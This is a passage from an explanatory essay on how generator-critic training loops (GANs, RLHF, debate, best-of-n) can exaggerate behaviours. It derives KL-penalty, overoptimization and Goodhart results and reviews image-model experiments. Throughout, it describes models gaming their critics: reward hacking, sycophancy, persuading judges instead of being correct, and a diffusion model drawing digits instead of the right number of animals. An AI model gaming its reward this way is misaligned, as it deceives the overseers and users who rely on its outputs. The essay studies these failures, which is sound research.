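# How generator-critic training loops shape lasting behaviour in AI systems

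## What a generator-critic loop is and what would count as a lasting effect

In a generator-critic loop, a machine learning model called the generator produces outputs, a critic assesses them, and the assessment changes what the generator produces next. Developers use these loops to train image generators and to turn language models, which first learn to predict text, into assistants that follow instructions. The critic may be a person, a neural network, another language model or the generator itself in a different role.

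Suppose someone asks a language model how to descale a kettle. The model drafts several answers and a critic scores each one. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The adjusted model drafts new answers, and the cycle repeats over thousands of prompts. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) call the three stages generation, assessment and training in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*.

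In each round, the generator learns from its own output. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this on-policy learning and contrasts it with learning from examples from other sources. A loop can therefore amplify an occasional habit. If one answer in fifty opens by praising the question, and the critic scores praise slightly too high, praise becomes a little more common with each round.

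The critic's score is a proxy reward that stands in for the gold reward, the quality the developers care about. In this case, that quality is advice that gets the limescale out. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward by exploiting the critic's errors instead of doing the task better. Overoptimization means training past the point where the gold reward starts to fall while the proxy reward keeps rising. The way a loop is built may affect whether it does either, and whether it pushes a model towards extreme, attention-seeking or persuasive output.

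### Four questions that sort the loops

The main designs differ in four ways. The critic can be separate from the generator or the same model, and it can be frozen or trained alongside the generator. Its feedback can change the weights or only the context window, which is the text a model can read while it answers. The critic may give scores, write comments or argue.

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the critic is a second network, called the discriminator, which is trained to distinguish the generator's outputs from real examples. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the design in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), comparing the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to people's choices between answers, then trains the generator on the reward model's scores. Reinforcement learning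 from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the people with an AI model. In a direct variant, a language model scores the answers during training, without a separate reward model.

Debate training uses two critics, an opponent and a judge. The opponent earns reward by persuading the judge that the generator's output is wrong, and the judge's verdict serves as the reward. In self-refinement, a model drafts an answer, criticises it and rewrites it, but its weights do not change.

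| Loop | Outside critic or same model? | Frozen or co-trained? | What the feedback changes | Form of the feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | Outside | Co-trained | Weights | Score |
| RLHF | Outside | Usually frozen | Weights | Score |
| RLAIF | Usually outside | Usually frozen | Weights | Score |
| Debate training | Opponent critic: same model; judge: outside | Opponent critic: co-trained; judge: frozen | Weights | Opponent critic argues; judge scores |
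| Self-refinement | Same model | Frozen, like the generator | Context only | Comments |

The debate row follows the set-up in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), where the same trained weights serve as both generator and opposing critic, and a weaker judge evaluates the debate. Other designs, such as direct preference optimization, are borderline cases. In its basic form, direct preference optimization trains a model once on a fixed set of comparisons between answers. It becomes a loop only if developers keep collecting comparisons on the model's new answers.

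A model that criticises its own output tends to miss the errors it is prone to make. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that self-correction degrades when critic and generator share blind spots, and warns that a model that both generates and judges its training data may amplify its own biases. An outside critic can catch more of these errors, but it also introduces some of its own.

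A frozen critic's errors stay in place throughout training, so the generator has time to find them. A co-trained critic can learn to give lower scores to outputs that exploit an error once they become common, but co-training can make the process unstable. *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods* (Pfau and Vinyals, 2016) notes that training several models on separate objectives often ends in oscillation or in collapse onto degenerate solutions. One form of collapse in GANs is mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of output.

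Whether an effect lasts depends mostly on whether the feedback changes the model's weights or only its context. Tayal and colleagues write that a comment during a task improves a single episode, while feedback that enters training affects every later interaction. But feedback given only in context can also have lasting effects. Some systems save lessons to a memory that the model reads in later sessions, and developers can collect the refined answers and train on them, which changes the weights.

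A critic's feedback can take the form of a score, a comment or an argument. A score leaves out the reasons for the judgment, so training favours whatever correlates with high scores. Comments and arguments both include reasons, but a critic that argues is defending one side. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), for example, each AI debater is instructed to defend an assigned statement, use rhetoric as well as logic, and never concede.

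### The other "critic" in reinforcement learning

"Critic" has long had a different meaning in reinforcement learning, and the two are easy to confuse. In actor-critic methods, the actor is the model being trained and the critic is a value function, a network that predicts how much reward the actor will earn. *Le Critique* (2026) uses "critic" and "value function" interchangeably, as does much of the field.

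*What Broke & Why* (2026) gives a plain account of what the prediction is for. Training subtracts the predicted reward from the actual one, and the difference is the advantage:

advantage = actual reward − predicted reward

Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage, the reward minus the value function's prediction, is positive, and less likely if it is negative. Suppose an answer receives a reward of 0.7. On an easy prompt, where the value function predicted 0.8, the advantage is −0.1 and the answer becomes less likely. On a hard prompt, where it predicted 0.3, the advantage is +0.4 and the answer becomes more likely. The value function affects how much each answer counts, but the critic in a generator-critic loop is the source of the reward, such as a reward model.

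The reward model and the value function also behave differently during training. Besta and colleagues explain that the reward model normally stays frozen to keep the target steady, while the value function has to keep learning because it predicts the rewards of a generator that keeps changing. Many recent systems drop the value function. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training reasoning models, instead compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt. Researchers call such methods "critic-free", but they still use a reward, which can go wrong in all the same ways.

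The distinction is not perfectly sharp. Pfau and Vinyals point out that when the value function serves only as a baseline, even a bad one leaves the direction of learning correct on average. But some actor-critic methods train the actor to maximise the value function's estimate, and an incorrect estimate can then produce a bad actor, much as in GANs. They also show that a GAN is formally a kind of actor-critic method, in which the environment randomly displays either a real image or the generator's image and gives a reward of 1 for a real one. The generator cannot influence that reward, so it learns from the discriminator's prediction of it instead. A system can also contain both kinds of critic, as in *ACtuAL* (2017), which trains a discriminator and a separate value function.

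A value function can also become a critic in the generator-critic sense. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took a value function from a finished run on mathematics problems, froze it, and used its prediction of success as the only reward for further training. Among answers to the same problem with the same outcome, it scored longer ones lower, and a model trained on the raw score stopped reasoning. After Li and colleagues corrected the score for length and reduced it to pass or fail, training matched the results of a run with correct labels. Whether a value function acts as a critic depends on how training uses its score. If the score is the measure of success, the model being trained can exploit its errors.

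### What "extreme", "attention-seeking" and "persuasive" mean

"Extreme" can mean far from a reference model, which is usually a frozen copy of the generator from just before reinforcement learning. Researchers run the generator's outputs through both models and compare the probabilities they assign to the same text. The standard measure of the difference is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, and many training set-ups include a KL penalty that discourages it from growing.

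"Extreme" can also mean exaggerated on one feature, such as length or the number of compliments. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that a frozen critic drove answers to as many as 1,300 tokens (word fragments), far longer than those of the model they were meant to imitate. A model may also move far from its reference without exaggerating anything, for example by becoming reliably right at arithmetic. One that adds the same stock compliment to every reply may have moved only a short distance. A large KL divergence is therefore weak evidence of exaggeration unless someone has also looked at the outputs.

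Attention-seeking output uses emphasis, flattery or mannerisms that attract notice or approval without adding content. The term implies no motive. It can be measured directly by holding an answer's content fixed, adding or removing one of these features, and checking whether the critic's score changes. Sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice, overlaps with it only partly. Gushing praise around a correct answer is attention-seeking but need not be sycophantic, and a model that quietly agrees with a user's mistake is sycophantic without seeking attention. Kenton and colleagues list sycophancy and bragging among the behaviours that reward models and AI judges tend to overrate.

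An output is persuasive if it changes a listener's belief, which researchers can measure by asking for the belief before and after. True outputs can be persuasive too. A sound proof persuades, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that argument can bring people closer to the truth. An experiment on persuasion therefore has to measure correctness separately. Kenton and colleagues count the judge's votes for an answer and also check whether the answer is correct. The generator has improved if votes and accuracy rise together, but if votes rise while accuracy falls, it has learned to persuade the judge rather than to answer correctly.

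### Dispositions and four tests of durability

A loop has a lasting effect on a model if it leaves a disposition in the model's weights, meaning a tendency to behave in a certain way across many prompts. *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* (Sadasivan, 2026) similarly requires a disposition to be stable across diverse tasks and independent of accuracy on any one of them. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the related term "propensity" for what a system tends to do, as distinct from what it can do, and supplies test questions for 28 propensities, from risk aversion to narcissism.

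Tendencies need a different kind of measurement from abilities, because more is not always better. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give each task a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u* on the amount of a tendency that it tolerates. A model whose tendency has strength θ then succeeds with probability

P = A · σ(a(θ − *l*)) · σ(a(u − θ))

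where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, *a* sets how sharply success falls off near the limits, and *A* scales the peak to 1. One of their examples is a model with a bias towards red that must pick the fuller of two pots. With $100 in the red pot and $101 in the blue, a slight bias is enough to make it fail. With $200 in the blue pot, only a strong bias does. The pattern of failures across many such tasks gives an estimate of θ, and estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks that the researchers had held back.

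However, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues produced the different levels of bias by prompting. A measured propensity can therefore come from an instruction and disappear when the instruction is removed, which is why the definition of a disposition mentions weights. Sadasivan found that after training, a small model had picked up phrases of self-correction such as "let me reconsider" but fixed its mistakes slightly less often than before. Researchers testing durability therefore have to state whether they are measuring the wording or the behaviour behind it.

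Four tests show how firmly a disposition is established. The examples come from work that trained models on selected text or on other models' outputs, without a critic scoring each new attempt. They show that a model's weights can hold such dispositions, but not whether a generator-critic loop would produce them.

1. The behaviour appears without the prompt or critic that produced it. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), models went on choosing a trained belief about themselves more often than chance with no system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports trained traits that persist under harmless or barely related prompts.

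2. It appears on tasks outside the training. Models that had learned to describe themselves as incapable, in the same study of first-person reactions, also answered "I don't know" more often on unrelated tasks.

3. It withstands contrary instructions. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, told models to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves. Trained personas stayed recognisable more often, on average, than personas that came from a system prompt or from direct manipulation of the model's internal activity.

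4. It survives later training. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proposes a measure: the number of exposures to training with a competing incentive that it takes to reverse the disposition. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed a trait that faded but was still visible after ten generations of model-to-model training. That is suggestive, though it concerns a line of successors and not one model under further training.

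A disposition can pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, a habit that appears on every task may still disappear after a short run of further training, so "lasting" is best treated as a matter of degree. Each test also requires a comparison with the same model from before the loop, since otherwise a habit the model already had would be attributed to the loop. Self-refinement on its own cannot pass even the first test, because it doesn't change the model's weights and so has no effect after the conversation ends.

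## What the mathematics predicts

Two idealised loops show the extremes of how a critic can affect a generator. In the first, the critic keeps learning and learns perfectly, and the generator ends up reproducing its training data without exaggeration. In the second, the critic is frozen and nothing else constrains the generator, which ends up producing only the output that the critic scores highest. Training on human or AI feedback falls between the two, usually closer to the second, and a short formula describes the result.

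### A discriminator that keeps learning

In a GAN, the discriminator D looks at an image x and outputs the probability that it is real. The generator G turns random noise z into an image. Goodfellow and colleagues set them against each other over a single quantity, which D tries to raise and G tries to lower:

V(D, G) = E_real[log D(x)] + E_noise[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E stands for an average. The first term is high when D assigns high probabilities to real images, and the second is high when D assigns low probabilities to generated images.

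Now hold the generator fixed and ask what the best discriminator would do. Write p_data(x) for how often an image occurs in the real data and p_g(x) for how often the generator produces it. For each image, D has to choose the output y that maximises p_data · log y + p_g · log(1 − y). Setting the derivative to zero gives

D_best(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

Suppose sunsets make up 10% of the real photographs but 30% of the generator's. The best discriminator gives a sunset a score of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25 and any other picture 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7) = 0.56. Sunsets score lower, so the generator learns to make fewer. If it overshoots and drops to 5%, sunsets score 0.67 and the generator learns to make more. The incentive to change the share of sunsets disappears only at 10%, where every picture scores 0.5.

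In the general proof, substituting D_best into V gives −log 4 plus twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence between p_data and p_g. This divergence measures how much the two distributions differ, and it is zero only when they are identical. The generator therefore does best when p_g = p_data. At that equilibrium, the discriminator outputs 1/2 for every image, and the generator has no mannerisms except those already in the data.

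The proof assumes that the generator can represent any distribution and that the discriminator reaches its optimum before each small generator update. Real training meets neither condition. In their experiments, Goodfellow and colleagues updated the discriminator once per generator update. They warned against training the generator for long without updating the discriminator, because the generator then maps many noise values to the same image, a case of mode collapse.

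### A critic that stays fixed

If the critic is frozen, the generator's average score is the sum of p(x) · r(x) over all outputs, where p(x) is the probability of producing output x and r(x) is its score. This average can't exceed the highest score, so the best generator puts all its probability on the top-scoring output, or divides it in any way among outputs that tie for the top. *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* (2021) shows this for discriminators.

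In the sunset example, suppose the discriminator is frozen when sunsets make up 30% of the generator's output, three times their share in the real data. Sunsets will keep scoring 0.25, and everything else 0.56, even after the generator has corrected the excess. The generator's best response is therefore to stop making sunsets altogether.

In ordinary GAN training, each generator update treats the discriminator as fixed. *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) describes each update as a partial collapse towards the point the discriminator scores highest. The discriminator then lowers its score for that point, and the generator moves on. The two may settle or keep cycling indefinitely, depending on how fast each learns. The paper's remedy is to make the generator's update account for how the discriminator will respond.

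Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, derive the same collapse for language models and add that it does not depend on the critic being wrong. If a critic correctly identified the best possible poem about autumn, a generator that maximised the critic's score would write that poem every time. Loss of variety is therefore a separate problem from reward hacking. They acknowledge that someone who wants a translation may be happy with the single best output, but a model that always gives one answer can no longer express uncertainty by varying its answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the loss of variety to maximising average reward, whereas researchers had often blamed insufficient exploration.

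### How reward learning connects the two

GANs and RLHF come from different research traditions but share some of their mathematics. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) finds the link in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain demonstrations of good behaviour. The version used in the paper assumes that demonstrators produce behaviour x with probability exp(R(x)) / Z, where R is the unknown reward and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

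They then considered a GAN whose generator can compute the probability q(x) of its own outputs, and built the discriminator in this form:

D(x) = (exp(R(x)) / Z) / (exp(R(x)) / Z + q(x))

This is the best-discriminator formula from above, with the reward-based probability replacing p_data. Finn and colleagues proved that training this discriminator to distinguish demonstrations from generated behaviour changes R exactly as inverse reinforcement learning would, and that the generator's task becomes maximising R plus entropy, a measure of the variety of its outputs. The discriminator therefore contains a reward model, and the generator is an ordinary reinforcement learner. The equivalence is exact only for a modified GAN whose generator can compute q(x). Language models can do this, unlike the image generators in the original GANs.

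RLHF with a fixed reward model resembles a GAN in which the critic has stopped training but the generator continues. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) group discriminators and reward models as fixed, learned proxies that a generator can over-optimise.

A discriminator measures how the generator's output departs from the data, so the differences between its scores shrink as the output approaches the data. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) points out that the discriminator is constant at equilibrium, where it gives the generator no further training signal. A reward model, however, measures what people chose, and some answers will always score higher than others. Retraining it on the generator's latest answers can correct its errors, but training would still push the generator to concentrate on the highest-scoring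 answers, so something else has to preserve variety.

### What a KL penalty changes

In RLHF that something is usually the KL penalty. The generator π maximises its average score minus a charge for moving away from the reference model π_ref:

average of r(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The coefficient β sets the price of moving. The best possible generator is

π_best(x) = π_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a two-line proof. The objective can be rewritten as β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_best). The first term is the same for every generator, and the second is at its highest, zero, when π equals π_best.

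Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior belief and the exponentiated score as the evidence. The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution and that control theorists derived it in the 2000s.

The odds between two outputs are the ratio of their probabilities. Z cancels in that ratio, so the odds equal the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference in score. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) stress in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that small, linear differences in reward therefore become exponential differences in probability.

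Suppose a model can answer in a plain style or an emphatic one, full of bold claims and exclamation marks. The reference model is emphatic 5% of the time, and the critic scores emphatic answers 0.2 higher. At β = 0.1 the odds of 5 to 95 grow by a factor of exp(2), or 7.4, to about 37 to 95, which is a share of 28%. Suppose also that emphatic answers are in fact slightly less useful, with a gold reward 0.3 below that of plain answers. Setting both rewards to zero for the plain style gives these averages:

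| β | Emphatic share | Average proxy reward | Average gold reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 5% | 0.010 | −0.015 | 0 |
| 1 | 6% | 0.012 | −0.018 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 28% | 0.056 | −0.084 | 0.28 |
| 0.05 | 74% | 0.148 | −0.223 | 1.66 |
| 0.02 | 99.9% | 0.200 | −0.300 | 2.99 |

A modest scoring error has made an occasional style nearly universal. With each row down the table, the proxy reward rises and the gold reward falls.

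*Abstention as an Action* (2026) gives typical values of β in RLHF as 0.001 to 0.05, which are at the lower end of the table or below it. The comparison is rough because the result depends on the ratio of the score difference to β, and reward models use different scales. A score difference of 0.2 may be large in one system and trivial in another. The table also describes the optimum, which a short training run may not reach.

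Training for longer can have much the same effect as lowering β. Dai and Du describe a common type of update in which each step multiplies an output's probability by exp(η · r), where η is a step size. With a frozen critic and no penalty towards the reference model, k steps multiply the probability by exp(k · η · r), which is the formula above with β = 1/(kη). Doubling the number of steps therefore has the same effect as halving β. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty affected the gold reward in much the same way as stopping early.

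The last column of the table, in units called nats, levels off near 3 because making a 5% habit universal multiplies its probability by 20, and the natural logarithm of 20 is 3.0. For an output that the reference model produced once in a million times, the figure would be 13.8 nats. The penalty therefore strongly discourages gibberish but only weakly discourages mannerisms that the model already has. I expect it to be similarly weak against flattery or emphasis in any model trained on human writing.

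 Human writing contains plenty of both.

The formula also covers habits that vary by degree, such as answer length. Suppose the lengths of the reference model's answers follow a bell curve with an average of 200 words and a standard deviation of 50, and each extra word adds 0.001 to the score. The best generator keeps the same spread but raises the average by 0.001 × 50² / β words. The average answer grows to 250 words at β = 0.05 and to 325 at β = 0.02. Fewer than 1% of the reference model's answers were that long, so the critic is then scoring answers unlike most of those it learned from, and its scores are least trustworthy on such answers.

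Outputs with equal scores keep their original odds relative to each other, however small β is. GX-Chen and colleagues show that a rare correct solution therefore stays rarer than a common one, and they propose evening out the odds by raising the reward for good but rare outputs. This restores variety among high-scoring outputs but still relies on the critic to identify good ones. A model that cannot represent π_best exactly may lose even more variety. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small β pushes such a model towards ever fewer valid outputs, because repeating one safe answer is easier to learn than covering all of them.

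### Why an exaggerated habit can be slow to reverse

Let s be the share of emphatic answers in the example. Under plain gradient ascent, the push on the log-odds of that style is

s(1 − s) · [Δr − β · (current log-odds − reference log-odds)]

The bracket contains the critic's preference and the penalty's pull back towards the reference model. Both are multiplied by s(1 − s), which is 0.25 when the styles are equally common but only 0.001 when 99.9% of answers are emphatic. If developers correct the critic at that stage, the generator will recover very slowly at first, because it rarely produces the plain answers that would now earn more. *Abstention as an Action* analyses this problem in models that learn to decline every question, and shows that the usual KL penalty weakens along with the reward just when it is needed.

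The penalty also acts only during training, so nothing pulls the share back to 5% afterwards. Finding out how easily later training could lower it would require experiments.

### Why selecting for a noisy score selects for its errors

In the example, the critic consistently misjudged one style, but purely random errors also cause some trouble. The proxy reward is the gold reward plus an error, so an answer can reach the top of the ranking because it is good or because the error happens to favour it. The top-ranked answers tend to benefit from both.

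Gao and colleagues give the exact split for the simplest case, in which quality and error are independent, follow bell curves and average zero:

expected gold reward = proxy reward × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(error))

If the two variances are equal, an answer with a proxy reward of 2 has an expected gold reward of 1, so half of the apparent gain is error. The expected gold reward still rises with the proxy reward, so this kind of noise makes optimisation less efficient but doesn't make the answers worse. Gao and colleagues measured gold rewards that eventually fell, and concluded that simple noise couldn't be the only cause.

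One candidate is an error that depends on the content of the answer, as in the example, where every emphatic answer receives 0.5 more than it deserves. The dependence can be subtler. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a critic whose scores are correct on average at every level of quality, but noisy for middling answers and exact for very good and very bad ones. The highest scores then go mostly to middling answers with large errors in their favour, so stricter selection still yields middling answers. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

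The amount of preference data sets another limit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model the quality of possible answers as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They prove that the gain in gold reward cannot exceed

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence from the reference model, M is the number of comparisons behind the critic, and p is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If pM is 1,000, the useful limit on K is about 7.6 nats. Moving further cannot raise the ceiling, and it gives the generator more room to exploit errors. Ten times as much data adds only about 2.3 nats. The model leaves out any similarity between answers, which real reward models use to generalise, so the form of the limit is more informative than the numbers.

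### Errors with heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Financial returns are a standard example, whereas bell curves have light tails. A KL penalty's ability to contain a critic's errors depends on which kind of tail those errors have.

If a critic's scores exceed t with probability 1/t³, scores above 1,000 occur once in a billion answers. A generator that produces them once in a thousand answers adds at least 1 to its average score while diverging from its original distribution by only 0.013 nats. If it instead produces scores above a million once in a million answers, it gains at least as much with a divergence of about 0.00003 nats. The more extreme the scores, the less divergence the gain requires. If the scores follow a standard bell curve, more extreme scores require more divergence. Adding 1 to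 the average then takes about 5 nats through scores above 10 and about 50 through scores above 100.

Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that when the critic's scores have a heavy tail under the reference model, some generators achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to that model. If gold reward has a light tail, it hardly improves for generators that stay this close. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. Such a generator would look normal nearly all the time and very occasionally produce something that the critic wildly overrates. The formula for π_best also fails here, since it requires the average of exp(r/β) under the reference model to be finite.

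The outcome is much better when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. The factor exp((gold + error)/β) then splits into exp(gold/β) times exp(error/β), so the error doesn't change the distribution of gold reward at a given β. Kwa and colleagues prove that gold reward in this case grows without limit as β shrinks, provided quality has no upper limit.

They also tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. A search for text that the larger model would overrate found little worth exploiting. Using the best example in 1% of answers would have required about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by 0.03. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and the result is weak evidence about newer critics. Developers can also rule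 out the problem by capping the reward, though a cap introduces its own error where extreme outcomes matter, as in a trading system.

Even with heavy tails, the theorem shows only that bad solutions exist. Whether training finds one depends on how the generator explores, and an output that occurs once in a billion answers may never appear in training.

### Choosing the best of n drafts

Best-of-n selection uses a critic without training the model. The model writes n drafts and the critic picks the one with the highest score. When no two drafts tie, the result's KL divergence from the reference model is log n − (n − 1)/n, as Gao and colleagues note. This is 1.8 nats for 16 drafts and 5.9 for 1,000. Selection therefore stays fairly close to the reference model, and it can only return something the model wrote.

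Selecting the top-scored draft can still exaggerate a small scoring error. In the two-style example, suppose only style affects the score. The critic then picks an emphatic answer whenever at least one draft is emphatic, which happens with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is 19% for 4 drafts, 56% for 16 and 96% for 64. Because selection uses only the ranking, a scoring advantage of 0.001 would have the same effect as one of 0.2. In practice, other differences between drafts would often outweigh an advantage as small as 0.001.

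Selection affects the weights only if developers train the model on the winning drafts. A model that learned to imitate best-of-4 winners perfectly would be emphatic 19% of the time. This share would rise to 56% after a second round and 96% after a third, the same as after a single round of best-of-64.

### What the equations leave open

The theory predicts that a loop will exaggerate whatever its critic overrates, within the limits set by β, training time and the reference model's existing habits. This applies to any trait, not only emphasis, flattery or persuasion, so data are needed to find out which traits real critics overrate. If the critic had scored the plain style 0.2 higher, the same formula at β = 0.05 would have cut the emphatic share from 5% to 0.1%. A critic that overrates caution will produce a timid generator, and one that scores confident wrong answers above hesitant right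 ones will produce a misleading generator.

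## Experiments with image generators

Researchers have trained image generators against critics since 2014, and failures are often visible in the images. In GANs, where the critic keeps learning, the usual failures are lost variety and instability. Exaggeration is clearer in a newer kind of experiment, in which developers train a finished image model further against a frozen scorer.

### How mode collapse unfolds

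Metz and colleagues trained a small GAN on points that form eight clusters arranged in a circle. Their generator moved from cluster to cluster around the circle, repeating the partial collapse described in the previous section, whereas a perfect generator would have spread its points over all eight. It put most of its points in whichever cluster the discriminator scored highest, then moved on once the discriminator had lowered that score. The abandoned cluster's score then recovered, so the generator could return to it later.

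The generator never covered more than one of the eight clusters properly at a time. When Metz and colleagues made each generator update account for the discriminator's next ten updates, the generator soon spread over all eight.

The size of the discriminator matters too. In another test, each image contained three handwritten digits, giving 1,000 possible combinations. A GAN whose discriminator was a quarter of the generator's size produced about 31 of them, and one with a discriminator half the generator's size produced about 628. Looking ten discriminator updates ahead raised these figures to 327 and 817.

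Collapse is seldom as complete as in the eight-cluster test. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes total collapse as rare and partial collapse as common, with generators that repeat the same colours and textures or show one dog from several angles. Partial collapse is easy to miss because each picture can look fine. Metz and colleagues note that individual samples generally look better when the generator drops part of the data, since it can concentrate on the most typical images.

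### Cycling in a GAN with two parameters

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduced the problem to a system small enough to solve by hand, the Dirac-GAN. Every real example is the number 0. The generator has one parameter, θ, and always outputs θ. The discriminator also has one parameter, ψ, and scores any number x as ψ · x, with a higher score meaning "more likely fake". Both parameters are 0 at the equilibrium.

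Training changes them at these rates:

rate of change of θ = −c · ψ

rate of change of ψ = c · θ

Here c is a positive number that depends on the loss. Suppose θ starts at 1 and ψ at 0. The output is too high, so ψ rises, and a positive ψ pushes θ down. When θ reaches 0, the output is perfect, but ψ has climbed to its maximum of 1, so θ keeps falling. It stops at −1, as far from the target as it started, and the same process then carries it back.

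With infinitely small steps, the rate of change of θ² + ψ² is 2θ(−cψ) + 2ψ(cθ) = 0, so the two parameters circle the equilibrium forever at a constant distance. With steps of ordinary size, updating both parameters at once makes the circle grow, while updating them in turn produced stable cycles in the researchers' tests. The generator overshoots, but each overshoot changes the critic in a way that pushes the generator back, which a frozen critic cannot do.

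Mescheder and colleagues showed that a penalty on the slope of the discriminator's score stops the cycling. In the Dirac-GAN the slope is ψ, so the penalty subtracts γψ from ψ's rate of change, where γ sets the penalty's strength. The rate of change of θ² + ψ² becomes −2γψ², which is never positive, and the parameters spiral in to the equilibrium. They proved a similar result for more general GANs, but only when training starts close to the equilibrium. The cycling depends on real data occupying a thin region of all possible outputs, which is probably true of photographs.

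### What better losses achieve

Early in training, a GAN is far from its equilibrium, so the proof is of limited use there. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) found in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* that penalising the slope on real images alone was not enough in practice. They also penalised it on generated images and changed what the discriminator compares.

An ordinary discriminator scores each image separately. If one boundary separates real from generated images, the generator can move all its output just past that boundary and leave it crowded in one place. Huang and colleagues used a "relativistic" loss, which scores each generated image relative to a real one and so in effect keeps a boundary near every real example. They tried the combinations on the 1,000-digit test:

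| Loss | Slope penalty | Combinations produced |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Real images only | Training diverged |
| Relativistic | Real images only | Training diverged |
| Ordinary | Real and generated images | 693 |
| Relativistic | Real and generated images | 1,000 |

The second penalty made training stable, and the relativistic loss then restored the missing variety, so the two failures are separate, at least in this test.

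The resulting model, R3GAN, which used a modernised network, also did well on photographs of faces. Its Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much generated images differ from real ones as a group (lower is better), was 2.75, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2, the standard GAN of the preceding years. Its recall, a measure of variety, was 0.49 against 0.43. Huang and colleagues had not tested it on large text-to-image tasks or on high-resolution versions of ImageNet, a much more varied collection of photographs. Still, their results suggest that collapse and cycling can be avoided when a critic is trained alongside the generator.

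### A defect that the critic let through

StyleGAN2 was designed partly to fix a problem in its predecessor, StyleGAN, which produced a blob resembling a water droplet in most of its images. Karras, Laine and colleagues found this puzzling because a discriminator should have been able to detect such a consistent flaw (*Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, 2019).

"Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN" traced the droplet-shaped blemishes in StyleGAN's images to a step inside the generator. The network builds a picture from many grids of numbers, called feature maps, and this step rescaled each map to a standard average and spread. Rescaling can erase information about how strong one map is relative to another. The paper hypothesizes that the generator gets around this by creating a droplet, a very large spike that dominates a map's statistics and so lets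 the generator control the strength of everything else in the map. About 0.1% of StyleGAN images had no droplet, and those were severely corrupted. When the rescaling was removed, the droplets disappeared.

The discriminator's failure to penalise droplets therefore only partly explains them. The generator's design made them useful, and nothing suggests that they earned a higher score. FID did not reflect the droplets either, since it was 4.40 with the original step and 4.39 with the replacement that removed them.

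### Training against a frozen scorer

Most newer image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method called DDPO that treats each of these steps as an action. A scorer rates the finished picture, and training makes the steps that led to high-scoring pictures more likely. They applied it to Stable Diffusion with several frozen scorers:

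| What the scorer rewarded | What the model came to produce |
|---|---|
| A small JPEG file | Smoothed subjects with no background |
| A large JPEG file | Sharp edges and noise, and eventually no recognisable content |
| A high rating from a predictor of aesthetic quality | Artistic drawings in place of naturalistic images |
| A match between the prompt and an AI model's description of the picture | Pictures closer to the prompt, nearly all more cartoon-like or artistic |
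| The same match, for prompts that asked for a number of animals | Writing that resembled the number, with the wrong number of animals |

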